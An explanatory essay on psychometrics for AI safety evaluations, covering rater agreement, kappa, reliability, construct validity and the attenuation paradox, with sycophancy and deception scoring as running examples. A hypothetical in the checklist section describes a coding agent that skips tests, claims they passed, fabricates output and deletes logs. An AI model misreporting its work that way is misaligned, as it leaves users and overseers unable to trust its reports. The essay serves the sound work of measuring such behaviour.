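# Does Maximizing Rater Agreement in Safety Evaluations Sacrifice What They Measure?

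## The question, and the measurement terms it needs

Safety evaluations of AI models test how often, and how badly, a model misbehaves, for example by deceiving users, flattering them, or helping with requests it should refuse. A computer program can mark an arithmetic answer right or wrong, but much misbehavior shows only in the wording of a transcript, the record of what the user and the model wrote. Someone, called a rater, has to read the transcript and score it. Some raters are people, and others are language models prompted to do the scoring, called LLM judges. Raters often disagree, and evaluators tend to treat the disagreement as a defect. One common remedy is to ask questions with only two possible answers, which can make an evaluation more consistent but may also make it a worse measure of the behavior it tests.

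Suppose a user shows an assistant a plan for a restaurant that would lose money on every meal. The assistant calls the plan bold and well thought out, and adds near the end that rents in the area are rising. An evaluator wants to know how sycophantic the reply is, meaning how much it sacrifices the truth to tell the user what they want to hear. Two raters score it from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), and one gives it a 3 and the other a 4. The evaluator then asks them whether the reply was sycophantic, yes or no, and both answer yes.

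The 3 and the 4 are graded scores, judgments on an ordered scale of three or more steps. The two answers of yes are yes/no scores. The raters disagree on the graded scores but agree completely on the yes/no scores. But a reply that praised the plan without reservation and told the user to sign the lease today would also get a yes. Evaluators can also split the judgment into separate requirements, listed in a scoring guide, or rubric, such as "names the plan's main weakness" and "gives no praise the plan has not earned". Raters then score each of these rubric items on its own, usually yes or no.

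### Agreement

Percent agreement is the share of transcripts to which two raters give the same score. It is easy to compute and flatters the raters, because two people answering at random would still match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the rate at which the raters would match if each kept to their usual share of yes and no answers but gave them out without regard to the transcript. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, work through a case with 100 items, which could as well be 100 transcripts:

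| | LLM judge: yes | LLM judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: yes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Human: no | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 40 + 30 transcripts, so observed agreement is 0.70. The human answers yes half the time and the judge 60% of the time. By chance, they would both answer yes on 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of transcripts and both answer no on 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, which makes expected agreement 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

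The correction matters most when the behavior is rare, as serious misbehavior usually is. In another of their examples, the human finds 10 positive cases in 100 and the judge flags only five of those. Percent agreement is 95% and kappa is about 0.64. A judge that answered no to everything would still reach 90% agreement, but its kappa would be 0.

Sycophancy ratings show the same gap in practice. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) reports a pilot in which three annotators labeled 48 interactions. Pairs of annotators agreed 80.6% of the time on whether the user had given a cue for the model to follow, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles any number of raters, was only 0.46. Agreement on whether the reply had become epistemically worse was 87.5%, with an alpha of 0.72.

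Plain kappa treats scores of 3 and 4 as disagreeing just as much as scores of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when scores are close, so it suits graded scores better. Any comparison of agreement between formats therefore depends on which coefficient the evaluator chose.

Real data contain something close to the restaurant case. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had five people rate 73 responses that Google's Gemini models gave to prompts designed to elicit flattery or false agreement. An LLM judge matched the panel's yes/no verdicts at a kappa of 0.78, but its 1-to-5 sycophancy scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the panel's average scores. These numbers should be discounted somewhat, because Keough was one of the five raters and three others were family members. The 73 responses were also harder than usual to grade, since they were ones on which the judge's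 own votes had split. And the judge's verdict comes from a separate scale for refusal, so the verdict and the sycophancy score partly describe different properties. The results still support a warning that Keough also gives, that high agreement on a verdict is weak evidence about the graded scores collected beside it.

### Reliability

Agreement compares raters with each other. Reliability is a property of the scores, and classical test theory, the standard starting point in psychometrics, defines it by splitting every observed score into a true score and random error:

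observed score = true score + error

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variation in scores reflects stable differences between transcripts and 20% is noise. Agreement and reliability can differ. If one rater always scores exactly one point above another, they never give the same score, but they rank the transcripts identically and their scores correlate perfectly. Reliability also depends on how much the transcripts vary, so the same raters look less reliable when the transcripts are nearly alike.

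An important limit follows from the definition. Let X be the score, T its true part, and Y anything an evaluator might want the score to predict, such as complaints from users. If the error is random it has no covariance with Y, so X and Y covary only through T. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

correlation(X, Y) = correlation(T, Y) × √reliability

and since no correlation exceeds 1, the score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A score with a reliability of 0.49 can correlate with an outside measure at 0.7 at most. At a reliability of 0.81 the ceiling is 0.9.

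For LLM judges the ceiling can be fairly low. Keough also had four judges vote three times each on 1,200 responses, and differences between the responses accounted for 67% of the variance in the votes. If we treat that share as the reliability of a single vote, the ceiling is about 0.82. This is a good reason to care about agreement. When raters disagree at random, their noise limits what we can learn from the scores, and only more or better ratings can remove that limit.

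However, a true score in this theory is only the average that a transcript would receive over endless repeated scoring, and that average can be wrong. If every rater mistakes politeness for sycophancy, the mistake recurs each time and counts toward the true score. The square-root limit also assumes that the errors in one measure are unrelated to the other measure. Two LLM judges with the same blind spot violate this assumption.

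### Construct validity

Sycophancy is a construct, a property that evaluators infer from behavior because they cannot observe it directly. Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) gave psychology its standard account of how to test such inferences. They wrote that construct validation is necessary whenever someone reads a test as a measure of an attribute that no single observation or procedure defines. The investigator must then ask which constructs explain the differences in scores. Answering this requires a theory, however sketchy, of how the construct relates to other constructs and to what people can observe. They called these relations a nomological network.

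Their example is a test, X, that is supposed to measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking. They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which makes it unlikely that X measures academic ambition instead. Confidence in X comes from the whole pattern, including the lack of correlation where theory predicts none. Confidence in a sycophancy score would come from the same kind of pattern. The score should rise when the user has a visible stake in being praised, fall when developers tell the model to correct false premises, and barely correlate with the length of the reply. As one piece of such evidence, Keough reports that a short instruction to put truth above agreement lowered the average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16.

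Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, widened the idea of validity. In *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990), he defined it as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations people put on scores and the actions they take because of them. By this standard, a sycophancy score might be good enough for ranking models but too weak for deciding whether to release one. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) relays some theorists' objection that including the consequences of testing makes validity so broad that nobody can say where it has been established. This disagreement matters little for yes/no scoring, since both sides ask for evidence that the score reflects the construct.

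Rater agreement alone cannot provide that evidence. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, placed reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait using methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts using methods as different as possible. Agreement between two LLM judges with the same prompt and rubric is near the reliability end. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, write that random error harms reliability, while systematic error harms validity. When raters share a systematic error, it makes them agree more while making their ratings less valid.

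*Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) recounts a speed-dating study by Matz and colleagues that shows how this happens. ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of dates, and the researchers knew whether each pair had exchanged contact details afterwards. The raters' judgments correlated with one another at 0.21 to 0.35, but with the outcome at only about 0.12. Both the people and the model read negation as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction. This is one study and all the correlations are low, but it has an outcome independent of the raters, which most safety evaluations lack.

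An experiment on rubrics supports the same conclusion. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, identified the rubric items on which five LLM judges disagreed most and had a language model rewrite them more clearly. On a set of news summaries, the judges' agreement with each other rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha. Their agreement with expert ratings changed by −0.007, with a confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small gain or a small loss remains possible. On two further datasets, of medical conversations and casual dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard the researchers had set in advance. The rewriting did no detectable harm to validity, as measured by agreement with the experts, but the news result shows that higher agreement among judges is not by itself evidence that they are measuring the construct more accurately.

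### Cutting a score and asking a yes/no question

Evaluators can get yes/no scores in two ways, which discussions often conflate. They can collect graded scores and then split them at a threshold, which psychometricians call dichotomization, or they can ask a yes/no question from the start.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a chatbot's stored memories of a user make it sycophantic. An LLM judge scores each reply from 1 to 5, and the benchmark then cuts the scale to pass or fail, counting 3 or more as a failure. On 50 replies, the judge and a human gave the same score 54% of the time and agreed on pass or fail 78% of the time. Some rise is close to guaranteed when both scores are cut at the same point, because equal scores stay equal and some unequal scores become equal. Percent agreement therefore can't fall, but chance-corrected agreement can. Weighted kappa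 on the five-point scores was 0.73, and plain kappa after the cut was 0.54. The two coefficients are not strictly comparable, but they don't show a clear gain.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) instead used an LLM judge to decide directly, without using a scale, whether a reply suggested that the person asking had done something wrong. The judge matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of 300 responses, with a kappa of 0.63. This kappa is higher than the one in *PersistBench*, but the replies and the question also differ, so the comparison does not show that asking a yes-or-no question works better than dividing a scale at a cutoff.

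The routes differ in who sets the threshold. An evaluator who cuts scores applies one threshold to every rater and can change it later. Both raters of the restaurant transcript count as answering yes with a cut at 3, but they disagree with a cut at 4. When the evaluator instead asks "Was it sycophantic?", each rater sets their own threshold, so raters may agree or disagree for reasons that nobody recorded. An evaluator who cuts scores also still has the originals, while one who asks a yes/no question never collects them, though that question may be easier to answer well. Evidence that cutting scores wastes information therefore doesn't prove that asking a yes/no question does.

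### The argument

The case against maximizing agreement has four premises.

1. Evaluators choose scoring formats, rubric items and judges by how well raters agree.
2. Yes/no scoring raises agreement.
3. Yes/no scoring discards information about the behavior.
4. That information is worth more than the noise removed along with it.

If all four hold, maximizing agreement costs validity.

Published practice largely supports the claim about how evaluators choose. Pulipaka and colleagues tested scales of five to ten points on 30 samples with three LLM judges. They settled on the five-point scale, on which all three judges gave the same score 40% of the time, compared with 13% on the ten-point scale. They then chose their judge mainly by how well it matched human scores. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) goes further and keeps or drops rubric items based on inter-judge agreement alone, without human labels.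 *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) defends its rubrics for judging safety partly on the grounds that different judge models agree on more than 93% of verdicts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, presents replacing graded scales with yes/no checks as a cure for ambiguity and cites HealthBench, a medical benchmark with 48,562 yes/no items written by physicians.

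Agreement is seldom the only consideration, though, and pursuing it does not always lead to yes/no scoring. *Beyond Binary Labels* also checks its judge against human labels. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several numeric scales and found that people and LLM judges agreed best on a 0-to-5 scale, so an evaluator who followed this finding would keep a graded score. Selecting for agreement can even bring judges' scores closer to people's. On one benchmark, the filter in *CalibratedRubric* raised agreement with human gold labels (the scores treated as correct) from 0.604 to 0.743. It did so by covering less, a tradeoff psychometricians call bandwidth versus fidelity.

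Most of the dispute is about whether the lost detail outweighs the lost noise, and the formula for the square-root limit shows why the answer is not obvious. In an invented example, the stable part of a graded score correlates at 0.9 with real sycophancy, and the stable part of a cruder yes/no score correlates at 0.75. If the graded score has a reliability of 0.5 and the yes/no score 0.8, the graded score's correlation with sycophancy is 0.9 × √0.5, or about 0.64, and the yes/no score's is 0.75 × √0.8, or about 0.67, so the yes/no score is the better measure. If the graded score's reliability were 0.7 instead, its correlation would be about 0.75, and an evaluator who chose the yes/no score for its higher reliability would have chosen the worse measure. This problem is related to what psychometricians call the attenuation paradox.

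## Does yes/no scoring make raters agree more?

The second premise is that yes/no scoring raises agreement. It nearly always raises percent agreement. But a statistic that gives partial credit for close scores can fall when an evaluator converts the same scores to yes/no. Much of the published evidence for yes/no scoring also uses measures that tend to rise whenever raters have fewer options.

### One pair of raters, several statistics

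Suppose two raters read the same transcripts and each form an impression of how sycophantic each reply is. Their impressions are continuous and normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.8 between the raters. In everything that follows, only the way the raters report these impressions changes.

First, each rater answers yes for the half of the transcripts that seem more sycophantic and no for the rest. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, give the formula for the correlation between two normal variables after a cut at the median of each:

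correlation after the cut = (2/π) × arcsin(correlation before the cut)

The arcsine of 0.8 is 0.927 radians, and multiplying that by 2/π gives 0.59, so the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.59. Each rater says yes half the time, so they would agree on 50% of transcripts by chance. They agree on about 79.5%, so kappa is (0.795 − 0.50) / 0.50, which is also 0.59.

Next, the raters use a five-point scale and give each score to a fifth of the transcripts. They give the same score only 47% of the time. They would do so 20% of the time by chance, so plain kappa is 0.33. Weighted kappa is 0.75 if the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the scores, as it does in the most common version. The last column of the table shows yes/no scoring with the cutoff moved so that each rater flags only the worst 5% of transcripts.

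| | Five equal levels | Yes/no, cut at the median | Yes/no, worst 5% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 47% | 80% | 95% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 20% | 50% | 90.5% |
| Plain kappa | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Weighted kappa (squared distances) | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

The raters are equally good in every column, but an evaluator would choose yes/no scoring if they went by percent agreement or plain kappa, and the five-point scale if they went by weighted kappa.

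I think weighted kappa better measures how closely the two sets of scores track each other. When one rater gives each score as often as the other does, it equals the ordinary correlation between their scores. On yes/no scores it is the same as plain kappa, so 0.75 and 0.59 can be compared. But it is lenient on small disagreements. On a five-point scale, it counts a one-point disagreement a sixteenth as much as a disagreement between 1 and 5. If a company would release a model that scored 2 and hold back one that scored 3, a disagreement between 2 and 3 matters far more than that.

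Cutting scores into yes/no made them less reliable in simulations by MacCallum and colleagues. They were testing a defence they had often heard, that a rough measure can't support fine distinctions but can at least tell high from low, so the cut score should be more reliable. They generated 10,000 scores at each of four levels of reliability and cut them at the median. What counts as the true score after a cut is debatable, so they tried three definitions: the original true score, the true score cut at its own median, and the average yes/no score over endless repetition, which is the classical definition. Scores that began with a reliability of 0.80 ended at 0.51, 0.50 and 0.60 respectively. The last figure is almost the same as the 0.59 in the worked case because the correlation between two equally accurate raters with independent errors is the reliability of either one. Cuts further from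 the median lowered reliability more.

Converting scores to yes/no makes them match more often but also makes them less reliable. The simulation assumes that raters' errors are random and that the conversion doesn't change their underlying impressions, which is fair for scores that already exist.

### When failures are rare

The third column of the table is closest to most safety evaluations, in which serious failures are uncommon. Each rater flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts, and both flag about 25 of the same ones. They disagree on 50 transcripts and agree on about 950, but they would have agreed on roughly 905 if each had flagged 50 at random. Almost all of their agreement is on transcripts that neither flagged, and when one rater flags a transcript, the other flags it only half the time.

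Rao and Callison-Burch give a similar example, a judge that always answers no. If the correct answer is yes for 5% of transcripts, this judge would be right 95% of the time. Our two raters agree with each other just as often, but each finds half of the transcripts the other flags, while the judge would find none.

Kappa identifies the useless judge, but it becomes unstable when failures are very rare. Suppose each rater flags only two transcripts in 1,000. Kappa is about 0 if they share neither, 0.5 if they share one and 1 if they share both, while percent agreement is at least 99.6% in all three cases. To test whether raters can recognize a rare behavior, an evaluator needs a sample with many more examples of it than ordinary use would supply.

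Kappa from such a sample may not carry over to the full evaluation, because it depends on the base rate. Pulipaka and colleagues checked their sycophancy judge on 50 replies, and the human annotator's scores put 31 of them over the threshold for failure. On the full benchmark, the median model failed 97.8% of the sycophancy tests. Part of the difference arises because a model fails a test if any of its three replies fails. Still, the kappa of 0.54 from the mixed sample is weak evidence of how well the judge can pick out the few good replies from a model that nearly always fails.

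Reporting more statistics does not necessarily help. Rao and Callison-Burch show that five common coefficients are always equal on yes/no data, provided both raters use both answers: Pearson's correlation, Spearman's rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's applied to ranks, and ranking a two-valued variable only relabels it. Kendall's coefficient compares how many pairs of transcripts the raters put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders, and on yes/no data these counts come from the same two-by-two table of answers as phi. Listing all five therefore adds no evidence beyond listing one. On graded scores the coefficients can differ, and the differences can be informative.

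Kappa does add some information to phi. It has essentially the same numerator, but it is lower whenever the two raters say yes at different rates. In the example where a human finds ten positive cases in 100 and the judge flags five of them, phi is 0.69 and kappa is 0.64. The gap shows that the rates differ but not which rater says yes more often. Swapping the judge's misses for an equal number of false alarms changes neither coefficient. These errors have very different consequences in a safety evaluation, so Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing the full two-by-two table, or at least precision (the share of the judge's flags that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it flags).

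Pulipaka and colleagues report both recall and precision. Their benchmark also tests for leakage, in which a chatbot brings up a stored memory in a conversation where it is irrelevant. On 52 replies, the judge's recall for leakage was 85% and its precision was 68%, meaning it caught 17 of the 20 failures the human found and raised eight false alarms. The kappa of 0.57 would have been the same if the sample had contained 25 failures and the judge had missed eight and raised three false alarms. They prefer a judge that flags too much, which is reasonable for a safety test but inflates the failure rates they publish.

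A single agreement score for a rubric with many yes/no items can hide poor agreement on some of them. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine a rubric with two items. One applies to 80% of responses and has a kappa of 0.9, and the other applies to 5% and has a kappa of 0.2. Averaging the two kappas gives 0.55. Pooling all the decisions before computing kappa gives more than 0.8, partly because the raters get credit for knowing that the first item is common and the second is rare. If the rare item is the one about dangerous behavior, an evaluator who sees only the pooled figure will not know that the raters agree poorly on it.

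### What studies of LLM judges found

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of scales. The researchers wrote 2,593 rubric items for grading the long reports that AI research agents produce. Nine annotators provided the human verdicts on 303 reports, and three LLM judges graded the same reports. Each verdict was "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied". For the two-level version, the researchers counted every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

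Sharma and colleagues used macro F1 to measure how closely judges matched humans. F1 combines a judge's precision and recall for one verdict, and macro F1 averages those scores over the possible verdicts. Macro F1 ranged from 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels and from 0.72 to 0.76 with two. They concluded that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

Some of that gain comes from having fewer verdicts to choose from. A judge that guessed at random, giving each verdict as often as the humans did, would have a macro F1 of one third with three verdicts and one half with two. That increase is nearly as large as the whole reported gain. If we rescale the results so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1, they range from 0.29 to 0.35 with three verdicts and from 0.43 to 0.52 with two, which is still a sizable difference.

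However, merging levels produces a gain like this even after correction for chance. If the two raters from the worked case used three equal levels, they would agree 65% of the time with a plain kappa of 0.47, compared with 80% and 0.59 after the median cut. Like plain kappa, macro F1 gives no credit for near misses, so when the human says "satisfied", it counts "partially satisfied" as just as wrong as "not satisfied". Merging could plausibly explain most of the gain, but I can't say exactly how much because the real verdicts weren't spread equally over the three levels.

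The claim about discriminative power has weaker support. Gemini's agent ranked first, OpenAI's second and Perplexity's third on both scales, with scores of 0.677, 0.664 and 0.566 on three levels and 0.615, 0.597 and 0.487 on two. So the middle verdict was not needed to rank these three agents. But three agents are too few for a strong test, and the study had no outside measure of report quality to show which scores were more valid. The study also collected no direct yes/no answers, because it derived the two-level verdicts from the three-level ones.

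Pulipaka and colleagues looked only at longer scales when they settled on five points. Their full results were:

| Points on the scale | All three judges gave the same score | Spread of scores, relative to scale length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.0% | 0.073 |
| 6 | 34.5% | 0.095 |
| 7 | 33.3% | 0.080 |
| 8 | 10.0% | 0.113 |
| 9 | 6.7% | 0.096 |
| 10 | 13.3% | 0.088 |

The five-point scale did best on both measures. Its exact agreement was three times that of the ten-point scale, but its relative spread was only about a sixth smaller. Exact agreement is bound to fall as a scale gets longer, which is why *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), a study of how the numbering of a scale affects LLM judges, avoids comparing the size of its effects between benchmarks. With 30 samples, the eight-, nine- and ten-point scales had three, two and four cases of full agreement, too few to show much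 about which of those scales is best.

Pulipaka and colleagues could next have tried four-, three- and two-point scales to raise exact agreement, but they did not do this for their two safety categories because they thought degrees of severity were meaningful there. They did choose a three-point scale for a third category, which measures whether a model makes good use of relevant memories, after finding finer distinctions hard to validate in a pilot.

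Their comparison with human scores fits the worked case well. For sycophancy, yes/no scoring raised agreement but lowered kappa from 0.73 (weighted) to 0.54, much as it lowered the invented raters' kappa from 0.75 to 0.59. For leakage, agreement rose from 54% to 79% while kappa fell from 0.63 to 0.57. This is roughly what we would expect if yes/no scoring removed none of the raters' errors.

Another part of the study, unlike the scale test, bears on validity. Six people compared responses from eight models, and the researchers used their ratings, 150 in total, to rank the models. The models' failure rates correlated with this ranking at about −0.9 in both safety categories, so the models that people preferred failed less often. Five-point scores reduced to pass or fail can evidently rank models whose behavior differs a lot. The researchers didn't report the same correlation for the average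 five-point scores, so the study doesn't show whether reducing them helped or hurt.

Evaluators who merge levels also have to decide where the middle answers go, and that decision can change the result. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests LLM judges on transcripts of AI agents using software tools, and lets the judges answer 0, 0.5 or 1. When the researchers reduced these to two verdicts, they moved every 0.5 to whichever side was correct. Judges that often answered 0.5 gained the most, and the new ranking of judges correlated with the old one at only 0.03. Because the rule counted every 0.5 as correct, this is no evidence that yes/no judgments are less accurate. But it does show that agreement figures can mislead when the rule for middle answers favors some judges. Sharma and colleagues used a stricter rule, counting every partial success as a failure.

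### When a clearer question helps

The best argument for yes/no scoring is that a yes/no question can be easier to answer well. The worked case doesn't refute this, because it assumes that raters have the same impressions whatever the evaluator asks. A rater using a five-point scale has to decide what separates a 2 from a 3, and two raters who see a reply the same way may decide differently. A specific yes/no question removes that source of disagreement.

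The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of language models, describes scoring guides written for an LLM judge. The developers tried to describe all five levels for each requirement, but found that for some requirements the levels were so close together that even experts would struggle to tell them apart. They used yes/no scores for those requirements and kept five-point scales for the others. The report gives no agreement figures for the two formats, but the developers' reason is a good one, because a difference between a 3 and a 4 that nobody can describe is probably not worth recording.

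In the worked case, five-point scores had a weighted kappa of 0.75 when the raters' underlying impressions correlated at 0.8. By the formula for the median cut, yes/no scores would reach 0.75 only if those impressions correlated at sin(0.75 × π/2), or about 0.92. This is a rough estimate of how much a yes/no question would have to increase the correlation to match the five-point scale's kappa. The increase is large, but it might be possible if the five-point scale is very vague.

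Raters can reach that level on specific questions. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an LLM judge and two of the researchers independently decided whether models' answers satisfied 664 yes/no rubric items. They agreed on 89.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.76. The study had no graded version for comparison, and reasoning steps are probably easier to check than flattery.

Better evidence about wording comes from outside AI safety. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) studied a checklist of 21 yes/no items for judging how fully researchers report a certain kind of statistical analysis. The paper compared human answers for 38 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder with answers from five language models, examined where the models diverged from the humans, and revised the checklist. Fleiss'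 kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, rose from 0.41 to 0.60.

The format was yes/no before and after, so fewer answer options can't explain the gain. Some of it may come from the researchers dropping four troublesome items. They also had to map the old human answers onto the new items, which could have moved agreement in either direction. But at least some of the revisions fixed real misunderstandings. One item asked whether a study reported the number of cases per class "for all models tested". The language models tended to answer yes if they found the numbers for one statistical model, while the human raters required them for every model.

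van der Kuil and colleagues solved this by splitting the item in two. One new item asks about the final statistical model and the other about all the models tested. A study can now satisfy neither, only the first, or both, so the two yes/no answers together form a three-step graded score. The raters had disagreed because the old question forced partial reporting into a yes or a no, and the revision gave partial reporting a place of its own. The same could work for sycophancy. Instead of asking whether the reply about the restaurant was sycophantic, an evaluator could ask whether it praised the plan beyond its merits, and then whether it failed to mention that every meal would lose money.

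Clear wording also helps graded scores. When Sharma and colleagues added short examples to their rubric items, macro F1 rose by 0.012 to 0.028 with two levels and by 0.025 to 0.036 with three. When a language model expanded the items instead, macro F1 fell by 0.15 or more on both scales. An evaluator with unreliable graded scores therefore has reason to try better descriptions and examples before giving up the scale, and to check the new wording against human verdicts.

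Even a real improvement in agreement on individual items may not improve the overall score. In the trauma studies, the revised checklist raised the kappa between GPT-5 mini and the human answers from 0.52 to 0.73, the highest of the five models. But reviewers would compare studies by their total scores, and when van der Kuil and colleagues ranked the studies this way, the correlation between GPT-5 mini's ranking and the human one fell from 0.63 to 0.41, making it the lowest of the five. The other four models' rankings moved closer to the human ranking, and with only 38 studies, GPT-5 mini's fall could be chance.

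## The attenuation paradox: how a more reliable test can measure less

Evaluators often add up the yes/no answers on a rubric and treat the total as a measure of how bad the behavior was. Psychologists have long scored tests the same way, and they usually check such totals for internal consistency, which is how strongly the items correlate with each other. The standard coefficient for yes/no items is the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, or KR-20. Cronbach's alpha extends it to graded items. If a test has n equally difficult items that all correlate with each other at r, then

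KR-20 = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A test therefore becomes more internally consistent as its items become more alike. In the 1940s, psychometricians found that beyond a certain point this weakens the correlation between the total score and what the test measures, even though greater consistency raises the square-root limit on that correlation.

### Gulliksen, Tucker and Loevinger

In 1945 the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen worked out that a test is most reliable when its items correlate highly and are equally difficult, with about half the people passing each one. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) quotes his accompanying warning that scores vary most when half the people get every item wrong and the other half get every item right. Gulliksen thought nobody would want such scores, but noted that classical test theory gave no reason to reject them.

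A year later, Ledyard Tucker explained the problem by imagining items with no random error. Everyone above a certain level of ability passes such an item, and everyone below it fails. If all the items are equally difficult, a person who passes one passes them all, so the only possible totals are zero and full marks. However long the test is, it sorts people into the same two groups as a single item would.

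Random error keeps real tests from reaching this point. People near the dividing level pass some items and fail others, so their totals fall in between and roughly indicate their ability. Tucker (1946), in *Maximum validity of a test with equivalent items*, calculated that with 100 such items, the total tracks ability best when the items correlate with each other at less than 0.3.

Jane Loevinger named the attenuation paradox in 1954. Attenuation is the weakening of correlations by random error, and the usual formula implies that less error always means less weakening. Loevinger called a property of a test paradoxical if validity does not rise steadily with it, and she objected that reliability, the most basic concept in psychometrics, was such a property. In this debate, "validity" means the correlation between the total score and the underlying trait, which is narrower than construct validity.

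### A ten-item deception checklist

Suppose an AI coding agent should have tested a program but never did. In one transcript, it writes a summary so vague that the user will assume the tests ran. In another, it states that every test passed. In the worst one, it also invents the test output and deletes the real log.

One evaluator writes a checklist with ten versions of the question "Did the agent mislead the user?" Three transcripts with mild, moderate and severe deception all score 10, and an honest report scores 0. Another evaluator writes ten items of increasing severity, from leaving out a fact the user needed, to stating a falsehood, to fabricating evidence and destroying records. On this checklist, the same three transcripts might score 2, 5 and 9.

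Suppose deceptiveness is normally distributed across the transcripts and raters make no mistakes. If half the transcripts count as misleading, the repeated checklist has a KR-20 of 1, and its total correlates with deceptiveness at √(2/π), or about 0.80. If the items on the graded checklist are spaced so that every total from 0 to 10 is equally common, its KR-20 is 0.91, and its total correlates with deceptiveness at 0.97. The graded checklist measures deceptiveness better, although its items are less consistent with each other.

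Real items contain error, and Tucker's argument implies that some error can help. Take ten items of equal severity, each with its own random error, and suppose that half the transcripts get a yes on each. Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, derived formulas for this case, which amount to

correlation(total, trait) = √KR-20 × correlation(true total, trait)

The true total is the total with its random error averaged out. As the items become more alike, KR-20 rises, but the true total tracks the trait less well because it gets closer to all or nothing. For ten items, Lord's formulas give:

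| Correlation between items | KR-20 | True total's correlation with deceptiveness | Actual total's correlation with deceptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The total score is most valid when KR-20 is about 0.9. An evaluator who kept rewriting items to raise KR-20 from 0.91 to 1 would lower the score's correlation with deceptiveness from 0.90 to 0.80.

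Tucker did not want test makers to aim for unreliable items. In a second column, *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, Engelhard quotes Tucker's view that it is "safer for the reliabilities to be too high". The table supports this view for ten items, since validity is 0.18 lower when the correlation between items is 0.1 than when it is 0.5, but only 0.07 lower when the correlation is 0.9. Engelhard also quotes Frederick Davis, who denied that Tucker's results were a reason to write items of low reliability. The deception checklist supports Davis, because ten accurate items of varied severity do better (0.97) than ten items of equal severity with the ideal amount of error (0.90).

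But varying the severity helps only if the items are accurate. Suppose they are so noisy that the impressions behind the yes/no answers correlate at only 0.2 between items. Ten items of equal severity then give a total that correlates with deceptiveness at 0.77, and ten of varied severity give 0.73. Lord similarly found that in 100-item tests with correlations this low, items of equal difficulty distinguished better between people of similar ability than items of varied difficulty did, except among the most extreme 1% or so.

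### Linacre's simulation

Making the items more alike is one way to produce the paradox. Linacre (1996), in *True-Score Reliability or Rasch Validity?*, produced it by making people's abilities more varied without changing the items. He simulated giving a test of 40 yes/no items to 1,000 samples of 114 people. In some samples, people had nearly equal ability, while in others their abilities varied enormously. Because he had set each person's ability himself, he could check how well the scores matched it.

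Validity was close to the square root of reliability over most of the range, as the standard theory predicts. But validity fell in the samples with the highest reliabilities. Rosedith Sitgreaves had reported the same result in 1961 with a slightly different model of how people answer items.

Validity fell because people with very different abilities got nearly the same score. Linacre measured ability and difficulty in logits, units of log-odds. A person whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it, and a person two logits more able has an 88% chance. His items covered a range of only two logits. If the abilities in a sample have a standard deviation of five logits, more than a quarter of the people are at least three logits above average. A person three logits above average would get about 38 items right and a person ten logits above would get 40, so a seven-logit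 difference in ability changes the score by only two points. The same happens at the bottom of the scale.

Reliability keeps rising in such samples because extreme scores are repeatable. A person far above every item will get nearly full marks on any similar test. Validity stopped rising when the standard deviation reached about two logits and then began to fall. Linacre delayed the fall by converting scores to Rasch estimates of ability on the logit scale, which stretch out the ends of the scale. The validity of these estimates kept rising until the standard deviation reached three logits. Beyond that, the test was too easy or too hard for many people, and no conversion could recover differences the items had not measured.

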